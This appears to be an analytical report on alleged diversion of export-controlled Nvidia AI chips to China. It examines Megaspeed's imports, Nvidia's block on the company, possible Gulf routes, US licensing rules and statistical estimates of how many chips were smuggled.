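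| Financial Times, November 2026 | Speedmatrix, from one US-based server maker | December 2024 to December 2025 | $4.6 billion |

The C4ADS figure is second-hand, and The Information's first figure probably also comes from Bloomberg, since the amount and period match. The Financial Times figure, which the paper attributes to the trade data provider ImportGenius, is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's. It would mean that one subsidiary bought as much from one supplier in thirteen months as Bloomberg found for the whole group in almost three years. Both can be right only if Bloomberg missed a large share of the group's purchases. Otherwise, one of the two outlets attached the figure to the wrong company or period, and the published reports don't show which.

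The safest estimate is that the Megaspeed group had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by the end of November 2025. The Information adds Speedmatrix's $2 billion to this figure, which probably counts the same servers twice, because Speedmatrix belongs to Megaspeed and its imports should already be in the Malaysian data.

### Deliveries after Nvidia's block

Nvidia put Megaspeed on its block list in June 2025. Between October 2025 and February 2026, more than $800 million of Nvidia hardware still reached Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, according to shipping records that the New York Times reviewed. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that most of it was listed as containing Blackwell chips. The Business Times cites a separate record from Sayari, a corporate data provider, that shows Nvidia GPU baseboards arriving at Speedmatrix on 18 November 2025.

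Megaspeed bought its servers from server makers, so Nvidia's block worked only if those companies cooperated. The New York Times found that Megaspeed made most of its early purchases from the American branch of a Chinese company under US sanctions. Tom's Hardware reports that the branch was Aivres, a Californian arm of the Chinese server maker Inspur. Nvidia told the Financial Times that it refuses a server maker's sale if the server maker "identifies the company for any planned shipment". A server maker that already had the chips in stock, or named another buyer, could get around the block. Megaspeed may also have placed some of these orders before June 2025, though the last deliveries came eight months later.

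The New York Times showed Nvidia some of the records, but Nvidia has not explained why the deliveries continued. Its general counsel, Tim Teter, said only that the "voluntary block remains in place". Nvidia imposed the block itself, so breaking it was not in itself an export violation.

Nvidia's public statements in those months did not indicate that it had blocked Megaspeed. In November 2025, Jensen Huang told Bloomberg that the company had found "no diversion" of its chips to China. Crypto News Navigator, citing Bloomberg, reported that an Nvidia spokesperson said in December that the company had found no evidence of diversion by Megaspeed and that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders. These statements could have been sincere, since Nvidia may have blocked Megaspeed as a precaution after the Commerce Department's request. But Nvidia did not disclose the block until November 2026, so until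 then others doing business with Megaspeed had only Nvidia's reassurances to rely on.

### Serial numbers in Shanghai

Two Bloomberg investigations place restricted hardware in Shanghai. The first traced 22 Dell servers with Nvidia H800 chips, which Dell had sold to Aperia Cloud Services, to Shanghai Longteng Intelligent Computing, a company founded by Alice Huang. Bloomberg relied on documents submitted to Chinese authorities and checked the serial numbers with a person familiar with Dell's sale, according to Business Today. Nobody has shown how the servers got there or whether Alice Huang arranged it. Dell says it stopped selling to Aperia in February 2025 over concerns about diversion. Singapore has charged Aperia's chief executive with defrauding server suppliers. The chief executive has pleaded not guilty and Aperia denies wrongdoing, according to Business Today.

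This is good evidence because the serial numbers connect a particular sale to a particular place. It covers only 176 chips, though, assuming each server held the usual eight. The date of the transfer also matters, because the H800 came under the chip controls only on 17 November 2023.

The second investigation found newer hardware, which the United States had never allowed into China without a licence. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* carries Bloomberg's account. Shanghai Shuoyao pledged a GB300 rack, which holds 72 Blackwell chips, as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan (about $14 million). Reporters entered the rack's serial number from the loan documents into a public warranty database and found that the Taiwanese company Gigabyte had made it. Gigabyte would not say who had bought the rack. Another company, Shanghai Kezhan, described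 a GB200 server at the same site when it borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025 from a lender owned by a Shanghai government agency.

The size of the loan suggests that the collateral exists, though the borrower could have invented it. Eight-chip Blackwell servers sell in mainland China for more than 20 million yuan, so 72 chips might be worth around 180 million yuan there, and a bank could reasonably lend about half of that.

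The link between the site, called the Yangtze River Delta Project, and Megaspeed is weaker than its link to Alice Huang. Bloomberg found that the site's listed president was Kang Wei, whom others reportedly introduced as Huang's husband. Megaspeed used images of the site in a 2024 investor presentation that did not mention it was in China. Shanghai Shuoyao says it was one of Megaspeed's service providers and that the two had only "ordinary commercial cooperation". Engadget's *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center* notes that Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed diverted the hardware. Gigabyte's subsidiary Giga Computing supplied Megaspeed's Indonesian unit, according to trade records seen by Reuters, but Gigabyte has many other customers.

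None of the equipment identified in Shanghai has been publicly traced to a Megaspeed purchase. Dell sold its servers to Aperia, and the first buyer of the Gigabyte rack is unknown.

### The claim of 240,000 chips

In November 2026, The Information reported that at least 240,000 Nvidia chips, worth about $7.5 billion, had moved to China since 2023 through companies linked to Alice Huang. Reuters could not verify the figure. According to Mint's summary of the report, the total combines the $4.6 billion imported through Megaspeed, the $2 billion through Speedmatrix, and purchases by Shanghai Century Litong, which would therefore be worth about $900 million.

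Those values are for chips that the companies bought. If all of the chips had reached China, Megaspeed's data centres in Southeast Asia would be empty, but Nvidia catalogued about 86,000 GPUs there and Alibaba rents capacity in them. Speedmatrix was also probably counted twice, and correcting for that would cut the total to about $5.5 billion. The Information says most of the chips were H100s and H200s, but according to Bloomberg's customs data, more than half of Megaspeed's were Blackwells. The figure of 240,000 is better understood as a rough, high estimate of what the network bought.

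Shanghai Century Litong is a separate case because it is in China. It was founded in June 2023, and The Information traced one of its shareholders to Alice Huang's sister. It became an Nvidia preferred cloud partner that October, about two weeks after Washington announced restrictions on the A800 and H800. Some of its purchases may have been legal, since the restrictions took effect only in November and the H20 stayed on sale until April 2025.

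### Who owns Megaspeed?

The Financial Times gives an account of why Megaspeed exists. The United States blacklisted Inspur in March 2023, but Aivres could still buy from Nvidia because Nvidia decided that Aivres complied with the rules. Nvidia required server makers to show that large customers had three years of corporate records and were not majority Chinese-owned. According to the newspaper, several of Inspur's Chinese clients turned to Century Huatong, a Chinese game company, whose executives planned to buy an offshore shell company and present it as a neocloud. A game company's existing Singapore unit would have had the necessary records.

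The newspaper cites company records, trade data and unnamed people. Its most important claims, including that many chips travelled through several countries to China, come from the unnamed people. The company records are less direct evidence. For example, one connection to an alleged smuggler is that he and Century Huatong's chairman were once directors of the same company, which has since closed.

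Megaspeed's owner on paper is a shell company registered to two Singapore citizens, according to Mint. C4ADS found a web of ultimate owners who "may have ties" to China. Singapore's home affairs ministry described Alice Huang as one of Megaspeed's key controllers in June 2025, but Nvidia told the New York Times late that year that she was a sales executive.

Megaspeed's ownership could decide the case even if no one finds a chip in China. If its ultimate parent is Chinese, its imports into Malaysia needed licences under the 2023 rule, even if every server is still there. Otherwise, prosecutors would have to show that the chips were re-exported or that someone lied about who would use them.

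### What Nvidia's executives told Congress

Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 after acknowledging an affair with Alice Huang, and Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November. He says the affair lasted from late 2024 to early 2026, which includes the period when Commerce was asking Nvidia about Megaspeed and Nvidia blocked the company. His schedule for a trip to Beijing in July 2025, a month after the block, listed a dinner with Megaspeed and an hour with its "chairwoman", according to the New York Times investigation in The Business Times. It is not known whether he kept either appointment.

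Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang gave a closed interview to leaders of two House committees on 1 December and testified to the Senate two days later. He said he had learned of government investigations into Megaspeed "sometime in 2024" but could not recall when he heard about Nvidia's own block on the company, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. If that is accurate, Nvidia's compliance staff could block a large customer without making sure Huang knew, and he could go on dealing with that customer.

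Jensen Huang now accepts that smuggling happens. He told senators that it probably takes place among "our customer's customer's customer", but maintained that Megaspeed had not diverted chips, according to Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling*. His only stated basis for clearing Megaspeed was Nvidia's earlier investigations, and he said he wanted to "get to the bottom of" the new reports. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of lying to the public and investors, and he replied that his statements had been truthful.

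Teter spoke to the House committees on 2 December. According to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026), lawmakers said afterwards that he had contradicted Jensen Huang, and Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the Foreign Affairs Committee, compared Nvidia's controls to those of a company that makes video game chips. Both House interviews were closed, so only the participants' accounts are public. By late November, Nvidia had set up a board committee to oversee national security and export controls.

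US intelligence officials also say that Alice Huang passed information to Chinese intelligence. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that Beijing calls the claim groundless and that American officials disagree about the evidence. Attorney General Todd Blanche said in November that investigators had not reached a conclusion. Their conclusion would matter for Nvidia's security, but it would not show where Megaspeed's servers are.

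The investigation has also become a political dispute. Jensen Huang testified that Vice President JD Vance had assured Nvidia's board that his return would not threaten national security. The Justice Department was still investigating Megaspeed at the time. Democratic lawmakers are examining whether Nvidia influenced the Commerce Department's work on the case, and senators have authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he does not appear at a hearing scheduled for 17 December.

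### What would settle the matter

A physical inventory would help most. Inspectors would need to visit all of Megaspeed's sites in Malaysia, Indonesia and elsewhere within a few days, so that nobody could move servers between counts. They would also need to switch the machines on and read the serial numbers from the chips, since stickers can be moved. Megaspeed says it has hired a US law firm to make a full inventory of its GPUs and check its export compliance, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*. The firm works for Megaspeed, so its count would be more convincing if BIS or an independent auditor could repeat it. If all the imported chips turned up, the main suspicion would collapse. A shortfall would show how many were missing but not where they went, and for that investigators would need other records:

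- Malaysian and Indonesian export filings and freight documents since 2023, which could show servers leaving under other descriptions.
- Gigabyte's record of who first bought the GB300 rack, and the date of Dell's sale to Aperia.
- The server makers' orders behind the $800 million of deliveries, including when each order was placed and which customer it named.
- Super Micro's sales records, which Singapore has been requesting through US authorities since July 2025.
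- Bank records showing who financed Megaspeed's purchases and who ultimately controls the company.

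## Is the Gulf a smuggling route?

No public evidence shows that the Gulf is a smuggling route. As of December 2026, no government had publicly charged anyone with sending restricted Nvidia chips to China through the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia or another Gulf state, and none had announced a seizure of such chips there. Press investigations had not identified any shipment along that route. The suspicion rests on a few general statements, nearly all about the UAE.

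### The allegations

The earliest claim dates from January 2025, when the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model and US officials began asking how it had obtained its chips. DeepSeek says it acquired its Nvidia chips before the controls took effect. Press reports said intermediaries were smuggling AI chips to China through Singapore, Malaysia and the UAE. The claim came from one unnamed person who spoke to Reuters, and it included no company, date or quantity for the UAE. Details about the other two countries soon followed, when Singapore arrested nine people and said that servers had gone on to Malaysia. No comparable details about the UAE have emerged in the nearly two years since.

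In July 2026, after Washington eased chip exports to the UAE, Politico reported that Commerce Department staff had warned against doing so. Kayhan, an Iranian newspaper hostile to both governments, relayed the report in *U.S. Barters Advanced Chips for UAE's Role in Terrorist War on Iran*, so its wording needs caution. According to Kayhan, officials called the UAE "the primary diversion point for sensitive U.S. technologies" in the region. This allegation carries the most weight because Commerce staff can see licence and enforcement files. But the quoted phrase covers all controlled technology, and staff apparently warned in their memos that chips might be diverted in the future and did not describe any past chip diversion.

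In *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026), David Rybicki, a K&L Gates lawyer who handles export cases, says that controlled technology typically goes from the United States to a country such as Turkey, the UAE or the Maldives, and then to Russia or China. He was describing export cases in general, and the AI chip cases in the article ran through Thailand, Malaysia and other parts of Southeast Asia.

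Reporters and researchers who traced chip smuggling routes found them outside the Gulf. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have* describes smuggling through Taiwan, Southeast Asia and Hong Kong. The non-profit C4ADS found $13.4 million of Nvidia chips that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2022 and 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. But C4ADS worked mainly from Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data, so it would probably have missed any Gulf route.

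### Why the Gulf worried Washington

G42 is the UAE's main AI company. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the country's national security adviser and the president's brother, chairs it. According to Kayhan's summary of Politico, the Commerce memos cited G42's earlier dependence on Huawei equipment, systems that outsiders could reach, and executives with past links to Chinese technology firms. According to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025), G42 cut its business ties with Chinese companies in November 2023. The US licence requirement for the UAE took effect the same month. Most of these concerns are about who could use the chips or learn from them in Abu Dhabi, so they give less reason to expect that anyone would ship servers to China.

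The planned purchases were also very large. The UAE and the United States announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in May 2025. At roughly two kilowatts per Blackwell chip, including cooling, it could power about 2.5 million chips, or close to 6 million H100-equivalents. If about a ninth of them were diverted to China, they would provide as much computing power as Epoch AI estimates smugglers had delivered by the end of 2025. The campus will take years to fill, so this concern is about the future.

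Dubai's re-export trade is the third reason. Goods from around the world pass through the city's ports and free zones on their way to other countries, and a shipment of servers would easily go unnoticed among them. In the July 2026 rule that eased the controls, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), BIS calls the UAE a "critical global commercial and logistics hub." The agency says it keeps an export control officer there and works with Emirati authorities to stop procurement networks from exploiting the country's transport links.

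### What Washington approved, and on what terms

Unlike Malaysia, the UAE and Saudi Arabia have needed US licences for advanced AI chips since November 2023. BIS wrote in the July 2026 rule that it was still enforcing this requirement for the country groups to which both states belonged, which largely settles the dispute over whether enforcement continued after May 2025. A law firm's summary, Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A*, gives the same interpretation.

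| Date | Approval | Published terms |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Licences for G42 to buy Nvidia chips | Security measures designed to meet the licence conditions |
| May 2025 | Framework deals with the UAE and Saudi Arabia | Security and reporting duties for selected users |
| October 2025 | Exports to American companies in the UAE, such as Oracle | Reciprocal Emirati investment in the United States |
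| November 2025 | Up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each for G42 and Humain | Security and reporting requirements |
| July 2026 | Licence-free purchases by the UAE government, G42, its cloud company Core42 and eight American companies | For G42 and Core42, expiry on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise |

Humain is Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company. The Commerce Department itself announced the November 2025 approvals, which were the first in the table with a stated quantity. Each covered chips equivalent to about 80,000 H100s. By then Megaspeed alone had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs into Southeast Asia, and it needed no US licence for them unless its ultimate parent was Chinese.

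The public knows little about the detailed terms of the May 2025 deals. Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* calls their security and reporting requirements "strict", but BIS does not publish individual licences. G42 has described more of its own arrangements, telling Semafor that its security rules gave "verifiable assurance against diversion or misuse". Its data centres in the UAE are physically locked down and use hardware from Western countries only. They also keep computing equipment separate from systems such as cooling and security cameras, which makes it harder for a hacker to get in through a weak device. These measures protect the chips from outsiders but would do less to stop the owner from moving them, which is what prosecutors allege in most smuggling cases.

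In February 2026 G42 announced its "intent to develop and implement" what it calls an enhanced assurance framework. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, told a House committee that G42 would use cryptographic tracking and verify its end users, according to *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* (Combs, 2026). G42 would also build a "common operating picture" so that American officials could check that nobody was misusing the clusters. Helberg described the arrangement as a voluntary pilot.

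If G42 delivers this, officials would learn more about its chips than they learned about Megaspeed's. Cryptographic tracking could mean that each chip proves its identity with a secret key, which is much harder to copy than a serial-number sticker. Because tracking can miss a chip that is in transit or in a warehouse, Avellar and Grunewald recommend physical inspections when something looks wrong. They also propose asking owners at short notice to send back randomly chosen chips, which someone who had already sold them could not do. Helberg's description mentions neither inspections nor returns. If G42 builds the display from its own data, officials would also need some way to check that data themselves.

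The July 2026 rule then removed the licence requirement for the largest buyers. BIS still requires a licence for other companies in the UAE, so a new trading firm in Dubai cannot lawfully order a Blackwell server without one, as a Malaysian firm could at the time. G42 and Core42 no longer need a licence, and their entry in the rule sets no quantity limit and omits the reporting duties attached to the earlier approvals. Reselling to China remains illegal under other parts of US export law. The rule requires approval only for the final recipient and end users, not for purchasers or freight companies in between, although in several of the alleged smuggling cases goods were diverted while such companies were handling them.

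Combs reported in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (2026) that Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, called some of the criticism of the rule inaccurate and said the change would strengthen AI security. He pointed to an assurance agreement between the US and UAE governments and to the company's "regulated technology environment", its internal system for handling controlled technology. Any continuing duty for G42 to report on its chips would therefore have to come mainly from the agreement between the governments.

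G42 could also lose its access. If G42 and Core42 have not become American companies by 6 April 2027, they must apply to BIS to keep their status. The rule does not define an American company, and EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) reports that export control specialists had never seen such a condition. Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran* cites unnamed people who say Emirati officials have indicated that G42 plans to become mostly American-owned. June Park, a political economist, thinks Abu Dhabi is more likely to keep its status without restructuring the company, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026). G42 says it will comply with all requirements but has not commented on its plans. The expiry date gives Washington leverage that it lacked over Malaysian buyers, and it is the closest precedent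 for a treaty that trades chips for commitments.

### Does licensing reduce diversion?

From November 2023 to November 2026, exporting Nvidia AI chips to the Gulf required a US licence, but exporting them to Malaysia did not. US prosecutors allege shipments through Malaysia in four of the six criminal cases and through the Gulf in none. On its face, this comparison favours licensing. BIS extended the licence requirement to Malaysia and four other countries in November 2026 because it judged the risk of diversion there unacceptable, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

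It also makes sense that licensing would work, because an official has to look at the buyer before the sale. In the Super Micro case, officials say Nvidia should have noticed that the Thai buyer, Company-1, lacked the 100 megawatts of data-centre space needed to run its servers, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, which cites Bloomberg. Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centres in operation. Nvidia replied that a start-up's growth plan in a friendly country was "an opportunity for America", not a red flag. Nobody in government had to settle that disagreement before the servers shipped, but BIS would have had to if the buyer had been in the Gulf. A smuggler could still fool a licence reviewer with a false lease, but would have to deceive the government as well as the seller.

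The comparison is still weak evidence, mainly because few chips had reached the Gulf when the known schemes took place. Suppose the Gulf had received a tenth as many chips as Malaysia, and the same share had been diverted and discovered. Given the four Malaysian cases, we would expect 0.4 cases in the Gulf, and the chance of seeing none would be about two in three. The tenth is an assumption, since the investigations described so far did not count Gulf imports, but the absence of cases would be unsurprising at any plausible figure.

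According to Combs, the arrival of the first Nvidia shipments was announced only in May 2026. The alleged schemes in the US cases took between 13 and 45 months to become public, so a diversion that began with those shipments would probably surface between mid-2027 and early 2030. The lack of cases so far is therefore almost no evidence of whether chips from the large sales of 2025 and 2026 are being diverted.

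The buyers differ too. A few state-backed companies and American cloud providers account for most of the approved sales to the Gulf. G42 wants a steady supply of chips for years and would lose it if inspectors caught it cheating, whereas a shell company in Malaysia can close after a few orders. Licensing may partly explain the difference, because it favours large companies that can satisfy BIS. The difference may also reflect how the Gulf states organise their economies, in which case requiring licences in Malaysia would do less to change the kind of buyer there.

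Smuggling in the Gulf would also be harder for outsiders to see. In Southeast Asia, reporters found the gap in Megaspeed's inventory through Malaysian and Indonesian customs records, Singapore's main case began with an anonymous tip, and Malaysia's customs service has publicised its seizures. In the UAE, G42's chairman is also the national security adviser, which makes the company an awkward target for local investigators. War has made inspection even harder. Strikes in March 2026 damaged two of Amazon's data-centre zones in the UAE, according to EnterpriseAM, and inspectors may not be able to tell whether missing servers were moved or destroyed.

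Washington's approvals depend on more than how well a country guards its chips. The July rule cites the UAE's help in the war against Iran. In January 2025 Sheikh Tahnoon and others agreed to invest $500 million in World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company started by the Trump family. Hindustan Times reports that Democrats call the investment a conflict of interest, which the White House denies. Whatever the reason for the change, it came after Commerce staff had reportedly warned against it. BIS's favourable view of the UAE in 2026 is therefore poor evidence that licensing had worked there.

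Vietnam is a partial test of whether a licence requirement closes a smuggling route, because chip exports there have also needed licences since 2023. Some of the chips that C4ADS traced passed through Vietnam, and some of those went on to Hong Kong. The requirement evidently did not close the route, though some shipments may have predated it, and Vietnam's chip-testing plants could provide an innocent explanation for others. The $13.4 million that C4ADS found for all three transit countries is a small sum, enough to buy about 48 servers with H100 chips.

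Smugglers also had little reason to set up a front in Dubai and apply for a licence while a company in Malaysia could buy chips without one. The absence of Gulf cases may therefore show only that licence requirements push smugglers towards countries without them, in which case about as many chips would still reach China. A better test started on 19 November 2026, when the licence requirement began to cover Malaysia and its neighbours. If smugglers respond by moving to Japan, Taiwan or the approved buyers in the UAE, investigators should start finding servers there, although their record so far suggests this may take years.

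## How many chips have reached China?

Prosecutors, customs officers and reporters have found only some of the smuggled chips, and researchers have estimated the rest. Their estimates range from 12,500 chips in a single year to computing power equal to 660,000 H100s over several years. The estimates differ partly because they cover different periods and use different units, and partly because researchers disagree about how much smuggling has gone unnoticed.

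### Estimating a hidden trade

Researchers can estimate the number of smuggled chips from either end of the supply chain. At the export end, they add up known cases of diversion and adjust for undetected ones. For example, if investigators know of 100 diverted chips and detect about one in four, the true number is about 400. At the Chinese end, researchers multiply the estimated number of dealers selling restricted chips by the estimated number each sells in a year.

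Both calculations need inputs that nobody knows, such as the share of smuggling that investigators find. Researchers therefore give each input a range and run a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a random value for every input from its range, works out the total and repeats this many thousands of times. The median is the middle result, and the 90% interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5%. The interval is reliable only if the ranges are, and for smuggling the researchers had to choose most of the ranges by judgement.

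### Four estimates

In October 2023, Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald published a forecast (CNAS 2023) based on simulations of the two large-scale smuggling routes they considered most likely. They estimated a 50% chance that more than 12,500 chips would reach China in 2024 if smugglers made a concerted effort and BIS kept roughly the same enforcement budget. They called the estimate highly uncertain.

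A June 2025 CNAS paper by the same two authors estimated how many chips were smuggled in 2024. Its median was about 140,000, eleven times their forecast's midpoint of 12,500. By then reporters had found brokers handling orders of 2,000 chips or more, whereas the cases known in 2023 had involved tens of chips at a time. The forecast allowed for a higher figure, but the gap shows how far off an estimate of the whole trade can be when it relies on a few small cases.

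The 2025 CNAS estimate covers the two kinds of smuggler described earlier, small shell companies and working cloud companies. For shell companies, CNAS assumed that 38 to 150 vendors in China were each selling 17 to 1,000 restricted chips a month. For cloud companies, it assumed one to ten fronts, each ordering 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40% to 99% of them. It gave a 75% chance that only the shell companies mattered, a 20% chance that both did, and a 5% chance that the whole framework was wrong. CNAS warned that it had concentrated on how smuggling could succeed and had probably understated the difficulties.

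*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, in the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, extended the estimate to the end of 2025. It added 312,000 H100e for 2025, from its own simulation, to the CNAS figure of 140,000 chips for 2024, for a total of 452,000. This treats every chip in the CNAS figure as an H100. Epoch AI calculates that about a third of the chips in the CNAS model were weaker A100s, which lowers the 2024 figure to 103,000 H100e and would lower ChinaTalk's total to about 415,000.

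ChinaTalk's 90% interval is also too wide, unless the same error affects both years' estimates. Its low end, 193,500, is the sum of the low ends for the two years (17,500 and 176,000), and its high end is the sum of the high ends. The true total would be that low only if both years were near the bottom of their ranges.

| Estimate | Period | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, October 2023 forecast | 2024 | 12,500 chips | Highly uncertain, according to its authors |
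| CNAS, June 2025 | 2024 | About 140,000 chips | 17,000 to 772,000 chips |
| ChinaTalk, 2026 | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100e | 193,500 to 1.345 million H100e |
| Epoch AI, April 2026 | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100e | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e |

Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 H100e corresponds to 466,000 physical chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers delivered 159,000 H100e in 2024 and 480,000 in 2025. (The yearly medians do not add up exactly to the median for the whole period.) Its figure is higher than ChinaTalk's mainly because it assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, each equivalent to more than two H100s.

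The intervals of the last three estimates overlap a great deal, but the overlap is weaker evidence for them than it seems because they share data. ChinaTalk's 2024 figure is the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI used CNAS's ranges for the number of vendors and their sales. All of them rely on the same few newspaper investigations. If CNAS was wrong about how much a typical vendor sells, the others contain the same error.

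### Diversion: counting the cases

Epoch AI made two estimates and then combined them. Its diversion estimate begins with a list of twelve alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts that it knew had failed. The list comes to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two entries account for almost 90% of that:

- The Super Micro case, at about 80,000 chips or 141,000 H100e. This represents the whole $2.5 billion that the buyer, Company-1, spent on servers.
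- Megaspeed, at 50,000 chips or 111,000 H100e. This is the gap between the company's reported imports and Nvidia's count.

The other ten entries add up to nearly 30,000 H100e. The largest is the Aperia case in Singapore, at about 10,000 H100s, and the smallest involves a college student with six chips.

Epoch AI adjusts these numbers to estimate how many chips reached China. According to the Super Micro indictment, most of the servers Company-1 ordered for the defendants went on to China, so Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of them arrived, with a midpoint of 75%. For Megaspeed, it assumes that between none and all of the missing chips arrived, with a midpoint of 50%. It also cuts the total for the whole list by 20% to allow for inaccurate reports. Finally, it divides by the detection rate, the share of smuggled chips that ever appear in a public case or investigation. Its central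 guess for that rate is 25%.

With midpoints in place of a simulation, the calculation is short enough to do by hand.

| Step | Calculation | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | 141,000 × 0.75 | 106,000 |
| Megaspeed | 111,000 × 0.5 | 55,000 |
| The other ten cases | Rounded up | 30,000 |
| Sum | | 191,000 |
| Allowance for inaccurate reports | 191,000 × 0.8 | 153,000 |
| Allowance for undetected cases | 153,000 ÷ 0.25 | About 610,000 |

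The full simulation gives a median of about 530,000, with a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. The simple version is close enough to show which inputs matter. Each row of the next table changes one input and keeps the others at their midpoints.

| Input | Values tried | Resulting total, H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 80% or 10% | 190,000 or 1.5 million |
| Share of Megaspeed's missing chips that reached China | None or all | 430,000 or 790,000 |
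| Share of Company-1's servers that reached China | Half or all | 500,000 or 730,000 |
| Accuracy of the reports | 61% or 94% | 470,000 or 720,000 |

Most of the uncertainty would therefore remain even if we knew what happened to Megaspeed's chips. The estimate depends mainly on the detection rate, which is the input with the least evidence. Epoch AI based its central guess on research into tax evasion, where investigators detect about 25% of offences, and corporate fraud, where they detect about 33%. It considered these better comparisons than drug smuggling because chip smugglers also leave financial records and have to deceive companies. Its report gives the range for the detection rate as 10% to 80% in the main text but as 10% to 60% in a note. At 60%, the hand calculation gives about 255,000.

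Detecting smuggling is also easier than stopping it. Customs officers cannot seize a shipment they have already missed, but an investigator who catches a smuggler in 2026 can find records of what that person shipped in 2024. Seizures at Kuala Lumpur airport in 2026 came to about $25 million, while the trade records discussed below suggest that smuggling through Malaysia may have been worth about $1.6 billion a year in 2024 and 2025. The interception rate may therefore be only 1% or 2%, even if the detection rate is 25%.

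The true detection rate is probably below 25%. The US cases took 13 to 45 months to become public, so many schemes from 2025 were probably still under investigation, or unknown, when Epoch AI compiled its list in April 2026. The Earthmade case, for example, became public that October and allegedly involved $300 million worth of servers. At about $35,000 per H100, that would be up to 8,500 H100e missing from the list. Shipments that never pass through the United States are also less likely to be discovered.

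The detection rate could be higher because the calculation needs the share of chips detected, which can differ greatly from the share of smugglers caught. Large schemes attract auditors, jealous competitors and journalists. If Super Micro's Company-1 and Megaspeed were by far the two biggest operations, investigators could have found more than half of the chips while missing hundreds of small traders. If there are several more operations of that size, 25% may be too high. There is no public evidence of how many exist.

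Individual entries can also be wrong. The two Singapore entries, Aperia and Li Ming, appear to come from dividing $390 million by $25,000 per H100. But the servers in the later Singapore charges were cheap enough that many probably held weaker chips, and Singapore has not established that any of them reached China.

Epoch AI writes that it is "almost certain" the true total exceeds the 300,000 H100e in public allegations. But its own diversion simulation implies roughly a one-in-five chance that the total is below 300,000, if the results follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, as the published interval suggests. The 300,000 figure could itself overstate smuggling if most of Megaspeed's missing chips are sitting in a warehouse.

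### What a new case changes

Adding a newly discovered case to the known total and dividing by the same detection rate is usually a mistake, because the earlier estimate already included an allowance for undiscovered cases.

The Information has alleged that about 240,000 chips reached China through a network including Megaspeed, but the claim is unverified. Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes* describes the chips as H100s, H200s and some A100s. If all of them arrived, they would amount to at most 240,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), though the true number is probably lower.

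The allegation covers Megaspeed's purchases, so it would have to replace the Megaspeed entry to avoid counting the same chips twice. That would raise the list from 191,000 to 376,000 H100e, or about 300,000 after the allowance for inaccurate reports. Dividing by the same 25% detection rate gives 1.2 million, twice the earlier estimate. However, the earlier estimate of 610,000 already included about 460,000 undetected H100e, and the new case may be some of those. If so, the total stays at 610,000 and the detection rate rises to 49%.

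Which result is closer depends on what the researcher expected the hidden smuggling to look like. A researcher who expected many small traders should be surprised by an operation this large, suspect that there are others, and raise their total. One who already expected one or two operations this large has less reason to raise it, having found one of them.

Before the Super Micro charges, ChinaTalk's simulation gave a median of 240,000 H100e for 2025. The charges led its author to raise the lower bound for smuggling, which increased the median by 30%, to 312,000. That increase of 72,000 is only about half of the 141,000 H100e that Epoch AI attributes to the case.

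Reuters reported on 1 December 2026 that Megaspeed's internal records showed contracts for $13.3 billion of Nvidia hardware. According to Dnews' *Αποκάλυψη Reuters*, the records cover 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, including equipment orders, customer prepayments, data-centre agreements and loans. Both an order and its prepayment could appear in them, and they do not show that any hardware reached China, so the $13.3 billion does not belong among estimates of chips that did. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

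### Resale: counting the sellers

Epoch AI's resale estimate starts from the market inside China, where dealers advertise openly. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors online and contacted 25. The next month the New York Times found nearly 100 stores claiming to sell restricted chips and spoke to 11. One vendor said that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000.

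For 2024, Epoch AI used CNAS's range of 38 to 150 vendors. For 2025, it widened the range to between 20 and 200 because fewer reporters had counted vendors. It assumed that each vendor sold between 204 and 12,000 chips a year, twelve times CNAS's monthly range. The geometric mean, the sensible midpoint for ranges this wide, gives about 75 vendors selling about 1,560 chips each, or roughly 118,000 chips in 2024.

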